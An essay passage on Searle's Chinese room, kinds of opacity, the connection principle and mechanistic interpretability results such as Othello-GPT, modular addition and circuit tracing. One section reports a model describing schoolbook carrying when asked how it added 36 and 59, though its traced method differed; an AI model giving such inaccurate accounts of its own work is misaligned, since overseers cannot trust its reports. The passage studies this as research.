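An engineer who works on an English-speaking language model is more like the people outside the room, except that she can also look inside. If the model has 70 billion weights, printing them at 500 to a page would fill 140 million pages. She could also print the activations for any reply. She knows that the question was about a burnt hamburger and that the answer "No" means the customer didn't eat it. But she may not be able to say which calculations identified the customer's anger, or whether the model used his anger at all.

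Both the engineer and the operator can give a complete account of the steps and still be unable to say what the steps mean. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes a network as mathematically "fully transparent", since every operation is explicit, but its logic as "largely semantically unintelligible", because people generally can't interpret the mathematics in terms of the things the network deals with.

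The symbols in Searle's room have meanings, at least to people who read Chinese, and a Chinese reader could quickly explain them to the operator. Perhaps nobody could do the same for the engineer, because no person chose the network's weights the way Schank's students chose the entries in the restaurant script. It is also unclear whether each weight has a meaning. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that the evidence doesn't justify a general belief that a network's units and weights represent individual aspects of whatever the network models.

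If a Chinese speaker took over the room and ran a language model by hand, then unlike Searle's operator she would understand the question and, once she had finished the arithmetic, the answer. But she still wouldn't know how the arithmetic had led to that answer, and neither would the model's engineers.

The two kinds of ignorance also differ as evidence. Searle uses the operator's ignorance to show that running a program doesn't produce understanding, which makes some sense because the operator is the one running it. The engineer only studies the model, so her failure to explain it isn't evidence that it understands nothing, just as a neurologist's failure to explain a patient's speech isn't evidence that the patient understands nothing. Kim's point that the room can't observe its own processing is separate, because it concerns what the system can detect about itself.

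Describing the operator's ignorance as "epistemic opacity" is a later reading of Searle. His 1980 argument concerns whether running a program is sufficient for understanding, and Humphreys published his definition of epistemic opacity almost thirty years later. Work on opaque networks now cites Searle's paper. For example, *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks, 2025) cites it along with Creel, Søgaard, Zednik and many studies of how networks work inside.

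The later vocabulary can also mislead, because calling something opaque suggests that it hides something. According to Searle, the Chinese symbols mean something to the people outside, but the program contains no further meaning that the operator has failed to notice. Supporters of the systems reply think it does, and that the operator can't see it because he is only one part of the system. Calling the room opaque to the operator doesn't settle which view is right.

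### Four combinations

If opacity were a sign that a system understands, or a sign that it doesn't, some combinations of the two ought not to occur. But it is possible to describe a case of each:

| | Opaque to us | Transparent to us |
|---|---|---|
| Understands | A human being | A human being whose brain scientists could fully explain |
| Does not understand | A climate model full of kludges | A small decision tree |

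People can understand things without being transparent. Crooked Timber notes that human minds are often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose previous sleep apnoea patients all happened to have bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses sleep apnoea in Eric, who also has bushy eyebrows, he suspects that his eyebrows influenced her. Mary may not know whether they did. Nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand what sleep apnoea is just because her reasoning can't be printed out, as a network's calculations could be.

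The climate model is opaque too, for some of the same reasons, such as its complexity and lack of an overall plan, but hardly anyone thinks it understands the weather. Schoeman (2025), in *Epistemic opacity*, argues that we struggle to understand modern networks in much the way we struggle to understand brains, and that their opacity may simply be what happens in complex systems. That may be right, but it doesn't make opacity a sign of a mind.

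A decision tree with two questions is transparent and lacks understanding. A transparent system that does understand is still hypothetical, because no one can yet explain a whole human brain. But if scientists fully explained Mary's brain, she would still understand English. Searle was willing to imagine a perfect science of the brain, and he didn't think it would eliminate anyone's beliefs.

Humphreys's definition would lead us to expect this, because whether a system is opaque depends on who is looking and can change when that person learns something, even if the system stays the same. Looking inside can still produce evidence about understanding. If we opened a fluent machine and found Block's enormous table of conversations, we would have a good reason to say that it understood nothing. But the reason would be the table, not the fact that we could now see how the machine worked.

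### Superman and Clark Kent

Searle did write about opacity in the philosophers' sense, which is a feature of sentences. An ordinary true sentence stays true when you replace a name in it with another name for the same thing. For example, if Superman is in the lift, and Superman is Clark Kent, then Clark Kent is in the lift.

In the comics, before Lois Lane learns Superman's secret identity, the sentence "Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly" is true. Replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" makes it false, because she thinks Clark is an ordinary reporter. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine called a position in a sentence "referentially opaque" if swapping names for the same person or thing there can change whether the sentence is true.

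Searle preferred to call such sentences *intensional*, with an s. In *Intensional reports of Intentional states and speech acts*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Intentionality*, he distinguishes this from *Intentionality* with a t, his word for aboutness. He thought we shouldn't confuse features of a report with features of the mental state it reports. The sentence about Lois's belief is intensional, but it doesn't follow that her belief is. Lois believes that Superman can fly, and her belief is true if a certain man can fly, whatever anyone calls him. If we write down only what she believes, "Superman can fly", we can swap the names and the sentence remains true.

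So referential opacity is a poor test for minds. It also occurs in sentences that aren't about anybody's thoughts. In Quine's best-known example, updated, 8 is necessarily greater than 7. The number of planets is 8, but it is not necessarily greater than 7, since there might have been fewer planets.

Referential opacity also differs from epistemic opacity in that learning more doesn't remove it. Someone who reads the comic knows that Clark is Superman, but the sentence about Lois's belief is still opaque for that reader. That would change only if Lois found out, and then we would just have two true sentences instead of one. Anything else she didn't know about him would produce another example.

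Both kinds of opacity appear in descriptions of what the operator knows. He can know about a thing under one description but not under another. Suppose a certain squiggle is the Chinese word for "hamburger". The operator knows that he is handing back that squiggle, but not that he is handing back the Chinese word for "hamburger". Similarly, an engineer may know the value of an activation without knowing that this activation tracks the customer's anger.

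### Aspectual shape

Lois thinks of one man in two ways. Searle used the term "aspectual shape" for the way a mental state represents its object. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he says that we can perceive or think about something only under some aspects and not others. A man may want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although they are the same thing, because he has never heard of hydrogen. The difference between the two desires has to matter from the man's own point of view.

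This led Searle to what he called the connection principle, which he had defended in a 1990 article and developed in the 1992 book. It says that a mental state can be unconscious only if it is the kind of state that could in principle become conscious. He numbered the steps of his argument, though he didn't claim that it was a simple deduction. Slightly condensed, they are:

1. Some things really have intentional states, while others only behave *as if* they did. We can say that water running downhill "tries" to reach the bottom, but it isn't trying to do anything.
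2. Unconscious beliefs and desires are real intentional states. A man in a dreamless sleep really does believe that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
3. Every real intentional state has an aspectual shape.
4. Facts about behaviour or neurons, described as such, cannot amount to an aspectual shape. Anything a man does to get water also gets him H₂O.
5. But while the man is in a dreamless sleep, neurons are all there is to his beliefs.
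6. The only sense in which his belief can keep its aspectual shape is that it could become a conscious thought with that shape.

On this account, an unconscious belief is a brain state that can cause conscious thoughts. Searle compares this to calling a liquid in a bottle poison because of what it can do, even if no one ever drinks it. He concludes that there are no "deep unconscious" intentional states, meaning ones that could never become conscious. This challenged cognitive science, which uses rules and representations that nobody can become aware of to explain how people see and speak.

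It also bears on machines. Ned Block had objected that there might be a "zombie" with intentional states and no consciousness. Searle asks what would make it true that such a creature was looking for water and not for H₂O. We could program it to say "I want water, but I don't want H₂O", but then we would have to ask what made its word "water" mean what ours does. He borrows an argument from Quine, who held that all the facts about someone's verbal behaviour are compatible with different translations, so that the same word could be translated as "rabbit" or as "stage in the life history of a rabbit". Searle concludes that there is no fact about what a zombie means, and that it therefore has no intentional states. If he is right, a language model that could never be conscious has none either, however carefully it distinguishes Superman from Clark Kent.

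Quine also applied his argument to people, however. Searle replies that we aren't zombies and that our words do sometimes have definite meanings, and most people will agree. But if people mean something definite even though their verbal behaviour doesn't settle what they mean, then something other than verbal behaviour may also settle what a machine means. Searle needs a reason to think that only consciousness could settle it.

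### Does a belief have to be able to become conscious?

Searle considers people who have the brain state that goes with wanting water, and who look for water, but whose brains can't make the desire conscious. They seem to be a counterexample to the connection principle. He answers that their brain state can still cause a conscious desire, as it does in the rest of us, but that something is blocking it.

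In a commentary on the 1990 article, Block used this answer against Searle. Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". Roughly, they drop it when the word comes from a verb that ends in "-ng". If you tell them that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call someone who does this a "blinger", and pronounce it like "singer". So they can't just have memorised a list of words. One explanation is that they unconsciously follow a rule, but this is the sort of deep unconscious state that Searle rejects. Block asks us to imagine people who are conscious of following the rule and have the same brain state as we do when we follow it. By Searle's reasoning about water, our state could also cause a conscious thought, but something is blocking it from doing so. We can imagine similar people for any unconscious state that cognitive scientists propose, in which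 case the connection principle rules out nothing.

Searle could reply that people who consciously want water exist, while Block's more conscious people are imaginary. But Searle was relying on what is possible "in principle", and it is hard to see why a brain state's powers should depend on whether anyone actually has the rest of the brain needed for those powers to take effect.

Fodor and Lepore argue in *What Is The Connection Principle?* that Searle never found a version of the principle that was both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. If the principle means only that a conscious state *with the same content* as the unconscious one is possible, cognitive scientists can accept it, since linguists consciously think about the rules of grammar that other people follow unconsciously. If it means that *the very same state* could have been conscious, it does conflict with cognitive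 science. But becoming conscious changes what a state does, perhaps so much that it would no longer be the same state.

Their example is having a word on the tip of your tongue. People can often guess the word's first letter and number of syllables, so some unconscious state is clearly involved. If that state had been conscious, they would have remembered the word. Fodor and Lepore doubt that remembering it would have been the same mental event as the unconscious state, just as a particular whisper probably could not have been a shout. They admit that this objection is technical. Their more serious complaint is that Searle never explains what consciousness contributes. For all he has told us, they joke, the difference between real and as-if intentionality could just as well be the humidity or the time of day. They say his only argument is that he can't think of anything else that separates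 the two.

That is a little unfair, since it is at least natural to think that Lois's two ways of thinking about one man have something to do with how he seems to her. But many cognitive scientists would prefer to explain the difference by saying that Lois has two separate internal records. One contains the name "Superman" and the information that he can fly, and the other contains the name "Clark Kent" and the information that he works at the *Daily Planet*. A remark about Clark brings up only the second record, so she doesn't think of flying. This explains, without mentioning consciousness, why the sentence about her belief is referentially opaque.

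Searle would object that the records are only more symbols, which somebody has to interpret. This applies his third axiom to the inside of the head. Someone who accepts the axiom will find the connection principle attractive, because consciousness then seems the best remaining candidate for what gives our thoughts their meaning. But if we reject the axiom, we can say that an aspectual shape requires only separate records, connected in the right way to each other and to the man. On that view, a system that could never be conscious might still think of him as Superman and not as Clark Kent, and researchers could investigate whether a language model does so by looking for the two records in its activations.

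## What has been found inside language models?

To find out whether a language model keeps separate records for Superman and Clark Kent, researchers have to recognise a record among billions of numbers. They try to do this in mechanistic interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations its parts perform. A layer's activations for one token are a list of numbers, each computed by a "neuron". Records are harder to recognise because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

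Researchers therefore tend to look for *directions*. If a layer has 512 neurons, its activations can be represented as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Moving that point in a certain direction might correspond to the customer in a story being angrier.

### Probes, interventions, autoencoders and circuits

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model registers that the man with the burnt hamburger is angry. She runs the model on thousands of stories that people have labelled "angry" or "not angry" and saves the activations at one layer. She then fits a small separate program, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations alone, and tests it on new stories. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by its own weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs "angry" if the total is above zero.

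If the probe does well, the activations contain information that correlates with anger. But the probe may only be detecting exclamation marks, and the model may never use the information. A more powerful, nonlinear probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations, as van Duijn and colleagues mention.

A causal intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe found. The engineer changes the activations partway through the calculation and lets the rest run. She can set some of them to zero, which is called ablation, or push them along the "anger" direction, which is called steering. If the push makes the model predict that the customer will leave no tip, something along that direction affects the prediction. That direction might still represent rudeness rather than anger, and a very hard push can produce activations that never occur in normal use.

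A researcher who uses a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders remove that need. Models seem to store more features than they have neurons, by using directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them:

1. It takes a list of activations from the model and turns it into a much longer list.
2. Training penalises it unless nearly all the entries in the long list are zero.
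3. It has to rebuild the original activations from the few entries that remain.
4. Researchers look at which texts make a given entry large, and label it accordingly.

In 2024 Anthropic used this method on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of such features. One was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and for photographs of it. When researchers held this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." Beckmann and Queloz (2025) discuss the case in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* and note that autoencoders can split one feature into several or pick up statistical accidents, so a feature's label is only a hypothesis until someone tests it by intervening on the feature.

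Researchers use circuit tracing to study how features produce one another. A circuit is a group of parts that together carry out a specific computation. One of the first circuits found, the induction head, completes repeated patterns. One component marks each token with the token before it. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in the text and "Michael" appears again, another component finds the token marked as following "Michael" and makes "Jordan" more probable. This works just as well on repeated strings of random tokens, so it is a very pure example of what Searle called syntax.

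To trace larger circuits, researchers replace parts of a model with a substitute built from readable features. For a single prompt, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then draw a diagram of the strongest links. The diagram describes the substitute, so they still have to check it by intervening in the original model.

### A board that nobody showed the network

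In 2022 researchers tested these methods on a small network called Othello-GPT, where they knew exactly what to look for. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

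Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of square names, such as "E3", and learned to predict the next one without being given the rules or any description of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. Li and colleagues also trained a version only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, then tested it on games that began with the fourth. Its top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time, so it can't have been relying on memorised games.

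They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least a fifth of the squares, not much better than about 27 per cent on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent, against 26.2 per cent on the untrained network. This comparison partly answers the worry that the probe computed the board itself instead of reading it from the network. An untrained network also contains information about the moves, but the same kind of probe could not recover the board from it.

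In a more important experiment, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the change and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so those predictions could not have come from memorised sequences of moves.

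Kenneth Li, the first author, compares the network to a crow that has listened through a window to people calling out their Othello moves. One day the crow starts calling out legal moves. The players find two kinds of seed on its perch, laid out in the pattern of their current game. They rearrange some of the seeds, and the crow's next call is a move that would be legal only in the new arrangement.

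A sceptic might reply that a nonlinear probe can find things that a system does not represent in any useful sense. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate model. Someone could work out where the jet streams are from the model's numbers, even if none of its variables stands for a jet stream, but nobody would say that the model understands jet streams.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) weakened this objection in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes based on this distinction were right about up to 99.6 per cent of squares. Editing the network's representation of the board also became much simpler, since adding a single vector at each layer was enough to cut the errors from 2.723 to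 0.10.

Later work has mostly confirmed this. Yuan and Søgaard repeated the test on several larger language models in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), and according to Beckmann and Queloz, the models learned very similar representations of the board. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), Cao, Hindupur and Ba looked for the rules as well as the board. Their probes could detect from the activations whether a move was legal and, if not, whether it landed on an occupied square, trapped no opposing pieces or was out of turn. They also found that the total probability the network gives to all illegal moves rises during a game to about 7 per cent by the 58th move. This figure is worse than Li's because it counts more than the top prediction. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses the information about illegal moves that their probes detected.

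### How much does the input give away?

A probe can score well because the answer is obvious from the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) therefore proposes that researchers compare each score with a "floor", the score achievable from simple facts about the input without the model. For Othello, Garg's floor uses a record of who placed each disc, ignores later changes of colour, and gets 80 per cent of squares right. The original linear probe for black and white got 74 per cent, so its score is not evidence that the model represents the board. The probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99 per cent, which covers more than nine-tenths of the gap between the floor and a perfect score.

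Other well-known results fare less evenly:

| What the probe read from the model | What Garg found |
|---|---|
| Where places in the world are | Spelling predicts much of it, but the probes do considerably better |
| Where places in New York City are | The probes do little or no better than spelling |
| Whether a statement is true, tested on a new kind of statement | Wording is no help, and the probes are nearly always right |
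| A user's age, sex, education and social status | The words of the conversation predict them about as well as the probes do |

The result about truth is the most relevant to understanding. Garg trained a simple classifier on the wording of true and false statements about which number is larger, then tested it on statements about what Spanish words mean. It was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The published probes, which read the model's activations, were right 97 per cent of the time when trained and tested on the same topics. So the activations contain something common to true statements about numbers and about Spanish that the wording doesn't reveal.

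Garg's method measures what information is in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. The evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board covers both points, and is better than the evidence for most claims about large language models. The representation contains more than can be read directly from the list of moves, and changing it changes the model's predictions.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

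Perhaps a network can predict almost perfectly with only a patchy world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* by training networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks chose valid next turns almost 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes suggested that they kept track of where the taxi was. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the networks' directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Forcing detours also made the networks' navigation break down.

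A program can make mostly legal moves in a game while knowing nothing about the board. In a simplified version of Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal as long as the column isn't full. If each column holds a thousand discs, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time. A better test is whether a network treats two sequences of moves that lead to the same position as equivalent, and treats different positions as different, over many subsequent moves and not just the next one.

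Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on a planet. Someone who had learned Newton's law of gravity from the orbits would need very few examples to do this. But the network predicted the wrong forces, and its predictions implied a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems. When Vafa and colleagues gave Othello networks new tasks in the same way, the networks tended to group boards by which moves were legal next rather than by where the discs were.

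These experiments are the best evidence that successful prediction doesn't require a coherent model of the world, but they don't show that networks can't have one. According to Cao and colleagues, who summarise the 2024 results, the failures in Othello came from a network trained on championship games. The network trained on random games recognised the same board when it was reached by a different sequence of moves, and coped when the researchers replaced some of its moves. Experts reach only a small part of the possible positions, so a network trained on their games has less need of a general method. In the planetary experiment, forces failed to appear even in a network trained on 20 billion tokens, which *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) connects with inductive biases, the assumptions that make a network prefer some solutions to others. On that view, the failure comes from a particular way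 of training and not from prediction itself.

Even Othello-GPT's accurate internal representation of the board may come from a collection of small rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted short chains of yes-or-no questions to its neurons, which described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. A typical rule, found in earlier work, is that if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. To test the descriptions, they switched off the neurons that supposedly detected when a certain diagonal made a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell almost to zero in 8 per cent of the cases where that diagonal made it legal, about ten times as often as when it was legal for another reason. Since the probability usually didn't fall that far, other parts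 of the network must be doing the same job.

The rule about A4 updates the network's internal board, and other rules use that board to find legal moves. These rules are therefore part of a world model, although people sometimes present them as a collection of tricks that replaces one. A person who plays Othello also has to apply particular rules to particular squares. There is an exception late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that at this stage the network often settles on legal moves before it has finished working out the board. Even then, editing the internal board changed the network's moves as expected, with only 0.112 errors per position.

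### Addition on a circle

Another small network learned a general method that researchers could write down mathematically. In 2023 Neel Nanda, working with a different group, trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. The network was trained on only some of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised the answers to these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, it began to get nearly all the other sums right too.

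Beckmann and Queloz explain what it had learned. The network turns each number into an angle, with 113 steps to a full circle. In our example, 55 becomes about 175° and 71 becomes about 226°. Adding the numbers then means adding the angles, which the network does without ever writing down an angle. It stores each one as a sine and a cosine, and combines them by two identities from school trigonometry:

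cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

For 55 and 71, the first identity gives about 0.75, which is also the cosine of the angle for 13. The full turn disappears by itself, because sines and cosines repeat every 360°. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate *C* from 0 to 112 a score:

cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*

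The score is 1 when *C* is the angle of the right answer and lower for every other candidate. But the margin is tiny, since 12 and 14 both score about 0.998 when the right answer is 13. The network therefore does the same calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds, and adds up the scores. On a circle that turns twice as fast, the closest wrong answers are 69 and 70 instead of 12 and 14. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one circle scores much lower on others, and only the right answer scores 1 on all five.

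Nanda's group checked this explanation by ablation. They removed the parts that carried out the trigonometry to see how well the network did from memory, then removed everything else to see how well the trigonometry did alone. By repeating this at different stages of training, they found that the method had formed gradually while the network still seemed only to be memorising. Training also penalised large weights, which discouraged the network from keeping memorised answers, and its sudden success came as training removed those answers.

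The network started with part of the table, Book A in Levesque's Summation Room, and ended with something like the method in Book B, though nobody wrote either book for it. This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a network trained on examples can only store and recombine them. The ability is very narrow, however, and nothing in the network connects the numeral 13 with thirteen objects.

### From Dallas to Austin

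Circuit tracing has produced similar evidence from models in public use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The trace showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more probable. The model was therefore not relying only on a memorised sentence that mentions both cities. The trace also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a short cut alongside the intermediate step.

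If the model used the intermediate step, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. The researchers replaced the features for Texas with features for California, taken from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". With features for the Byzantine Empire, it answered "Constantinople". Block's table of conversations has no intermediate step to swap. The experiment also suggests that the model uses the same information about Texas in different sentences, which Searle's critics supposed a good rule book would have to do.

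The group also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when somebody asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

The model's explanation described how children learn to add at school, which wasn't how the model had done the sum. It learned to add by predicting the answers to sums, and to explain addition by predicting how people explain it. Nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method, so only the trace is evidence of how it did the sum.

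Lindsey and colleagues said their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. So the Dallas experiment shows that a model can answer a question through a sensible intermediate step, but not how often models do this.

### Can a model report on its own states?

Later in 2025, Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether everything a model says about itself only imitates how people talk, as the false account of addition might suggest. Kim used these experiments to argue that modern systems are not blind to their own processing. Lindsey recorded how a model's activations changed when a prompt was about a certain concept, such as bread. He then added this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might be injecting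 thoughts, and asked whether it noticed one.

Kim's figure of about 20 per cent is the success rate for Claude Opus 4.1 with the injection at the best layer and strength. The model reported nothing unusual when the injection was too weak, and gave confused answers when it was too strong. In a hundred trials with no injection, it never reported one. It could not have got the answer by reading its own output, because it reported something unusual before it had written anything about the concept.

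In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether the word was intentional. It usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also injected the matching concept into the model's earlier activations, it more often answered that the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. The answer therefore depended partly on the model's earlier internal state, and changing that state could make the answer wrong.

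A success rate of one in five is low, and the task is artificial, since nobody injects concepts into a model in ordinary use. But the result shows that some of a model's reports about itself, unlike the explanation of 36 + 59, depend on the states they describe. That removes one reason for treating every such report as worthless. It gives no reason to believe a model that says it understands Chinese, because researchers know of no pattern for "understanding Chinese" that they could inject and then check.

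### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models understand some things, in three senses. They start from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. Each of their three kinds of understanding involves a different sort of connection:

| Kind | What it connects | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
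| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Recall of facts; Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts, by a rule that produces them | Addition on a circle |

To count as conceptual understanding, a feature must respond to the bridge in many forms, respond to it more strongly than to anything else, and affect what the model says next. Some of the features Anthropic found are quite abstract. A feature for transport infrastructure was active for trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Another group found a feature for eyes that responded to the colon in a typed smiley face.

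Knowing that Michael Jordan played basketball requires more than having the concepts of Jordan and basketball. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for Michael Jordan make "basketball" more probable and other sports less probable. These links don't change after training, but the board in Othello-GPT's games changes after every move, so Beckmann and Queloz think Othello-GPT is a better example of keeping track of a world.

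They reserve the term "principled understanding" for cases like modular addition, where a model replaces memorised answers with a compact method. They were more doubtful that models could discover new principles after training, because models at the time did badly on puzzles designed to test this. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP make that doubt look out of date.

Beckmann and Queloz worry most about what they call the "motley mix", meaning that a model rarely has a single mechanism for a task. When a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "Jordan", while another responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes "football" more probable as well as "basketball". The better mechanism doesn't always determine the output. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but models are still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being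 institutions than one about apples being fruits, because other mechanisms respond to how believable the sentences are. Beckmann and Queloz compare the result to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and rarely consult one another.

People make the same mistake with valid arguments that have silly conclusions. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can notice the mistake and override it, and that we value explanations that cover many facts with few principles. This difference is a good reason to trust a model less than a person who gives the same answers. It's a weaker reason to deny that the model understands anything, since a student who uses a rule correctly on Monday and guesses on Tuesday still understood something on Monday. If they are right, asking whether "the model" understands arithmetic or logic is a mistake, because the answer may depend on which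 mechanism produced a particular reply.

### Is the programme misguided?

In March 2025 Google DeepMind said it was giving less priority to sparse autoencoders, which had been its leading approach. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) describes one disappointing result, in which autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The essay presents this as the latest in a series of failures. For example, one popular method for highlighting the parts of an image that mattered to a network produced almost the same picture after researchers set some of the network's layers to random values. In the language model BERT, a neuron that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence responded to quite different kinds when researchers switched to another collection of texts.

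DeepMind's result counts against autoencoders as a tool. The simple baseline was a linear probe on the same activations, so the activations contained the information about harmful intent and the autoencoder had lost some of it. This weakens the hope of listing all of a model's concepts automatically, and is a reason to be careful with labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge". The evidence from Othello-GPT and modular addition doesn't depend on autoencoders.

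The AI Frontiers essay also argues more generally that the behaviour of a present-day model, which takes up terabytes, can't be explained in a paragraph, because if it could, the model could probably have been much smaller. The essay recommends studying patterns across many neurons and ignoring the fine detail, just as meteorologists don't follow individual molecules and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron.

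This argument is persuasive about complete explanations, which an engineer might want before declaring a model safe, but a claim about understanding requires much less. To show that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, researchers had to find its representation of the board and change it, not explain all 25 million weights. Representation engineering, the approach favored in AI Frontiers, also involves finding directions in a model's activations and shifting the activations along them, which is what Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg did with "mine" and "yours". The two sides disagree mostly about how detailed a description should be, and both expect to find something worth describing.

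### More syntax?

Searle could accept every result in this section. Suppose the operator runs Othello-GPT by hand. The numbers on his scratch paper encode the board, but he doesn't know that he is playing a game. If he runs the network that adds on a circle, he is likewise only following rules for manipulating numerals. A circuit found in a program is a pattern in its syntax, and Searle's third axiom applies to complicated patterns as much as to simple ones.

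Searle would also ask what connects the pattern to Othello. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which applies a philosophical account of understanding to Othello-GPT, includes among its "bridge principles" the convention that each token stands for a certain square. Searle would point out that people supplied that convention. Even if the board is really in the network and not just in the researchers' interpretation, he would deny that it means anything to the network.

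This reply is consistent, and no discovery inside a computer could refute it, because whatever researchers find there will be a computation. But it puts very different systems in the same category. Early in training, the network that adds modulo 113 had memorised the sums it was shown and failed on the others. Later it could do nearly all of them. On Searle's view, it understood nothing at either stage, so the change wasn't a gain in understanding. He can correctly say that the later syntax was better suited to the task, but here "better suited" means that it follows the structure of addition. That is much of what teachers hope for when they want pupils to understand sums rather than memorise them.

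The reply also doesn't explain what more a brain would have. If neuroscientists found a circuit in a woman's brain that tracked an Othello board, and could change her moves by changing the circuit, they would take this as part of the explanation of how she understands the game, and Searle would agree. But the circuit would be a pattern of cells affecting other cells, and his appeal to the brain's causal powers doesn't explain what makes such a pattern a thought about Othello.

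## Is the meaning in the machine or read into it?

Anyone who says that a circuit inside a language model is only more syntax assumes that the machine at least has syntax. Searle came to reject even that assumption. In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he argued that a computer's syntax, like its semantics, exists only for the people who interpret it.

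### A wall that runs a word processor

Physics describes mass and voltage, but not 0s and 1s. In one circuit design, 4 volts stands for one digit and 7 volts for the other, but the engineers could have chosen the opposite. Ned Block had pointed out that one could even build the circuit out of cats, mice and cheese. Defenders of the computational theory of mind liked such examples because they seemed to show that computers resemble carburettors, which can be brass or steel. Searle thought the comparison failed because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, so nobody claims that you could make one out of pigeons, whereas a computer only needs states that somebody can treat as 0s and 1s.

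Searle concluded that everything is a digital computer under some description. He argued that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the structure of the program. A big enough wall, on this view, would be running every program, including any that a brain runs.

The wall is the best-known part of the argument, but Searle didn't rely on it much. He thought a stricter definition of computation, perhaps one that required the right causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude walls. His deeper objection was that syntax is relative to an observer. He wrote that we might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only if somebody used them that way. Similarly, we might find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but it would be a computation only if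 somebody treated it as one.

### Does this fit with the Chinese room?

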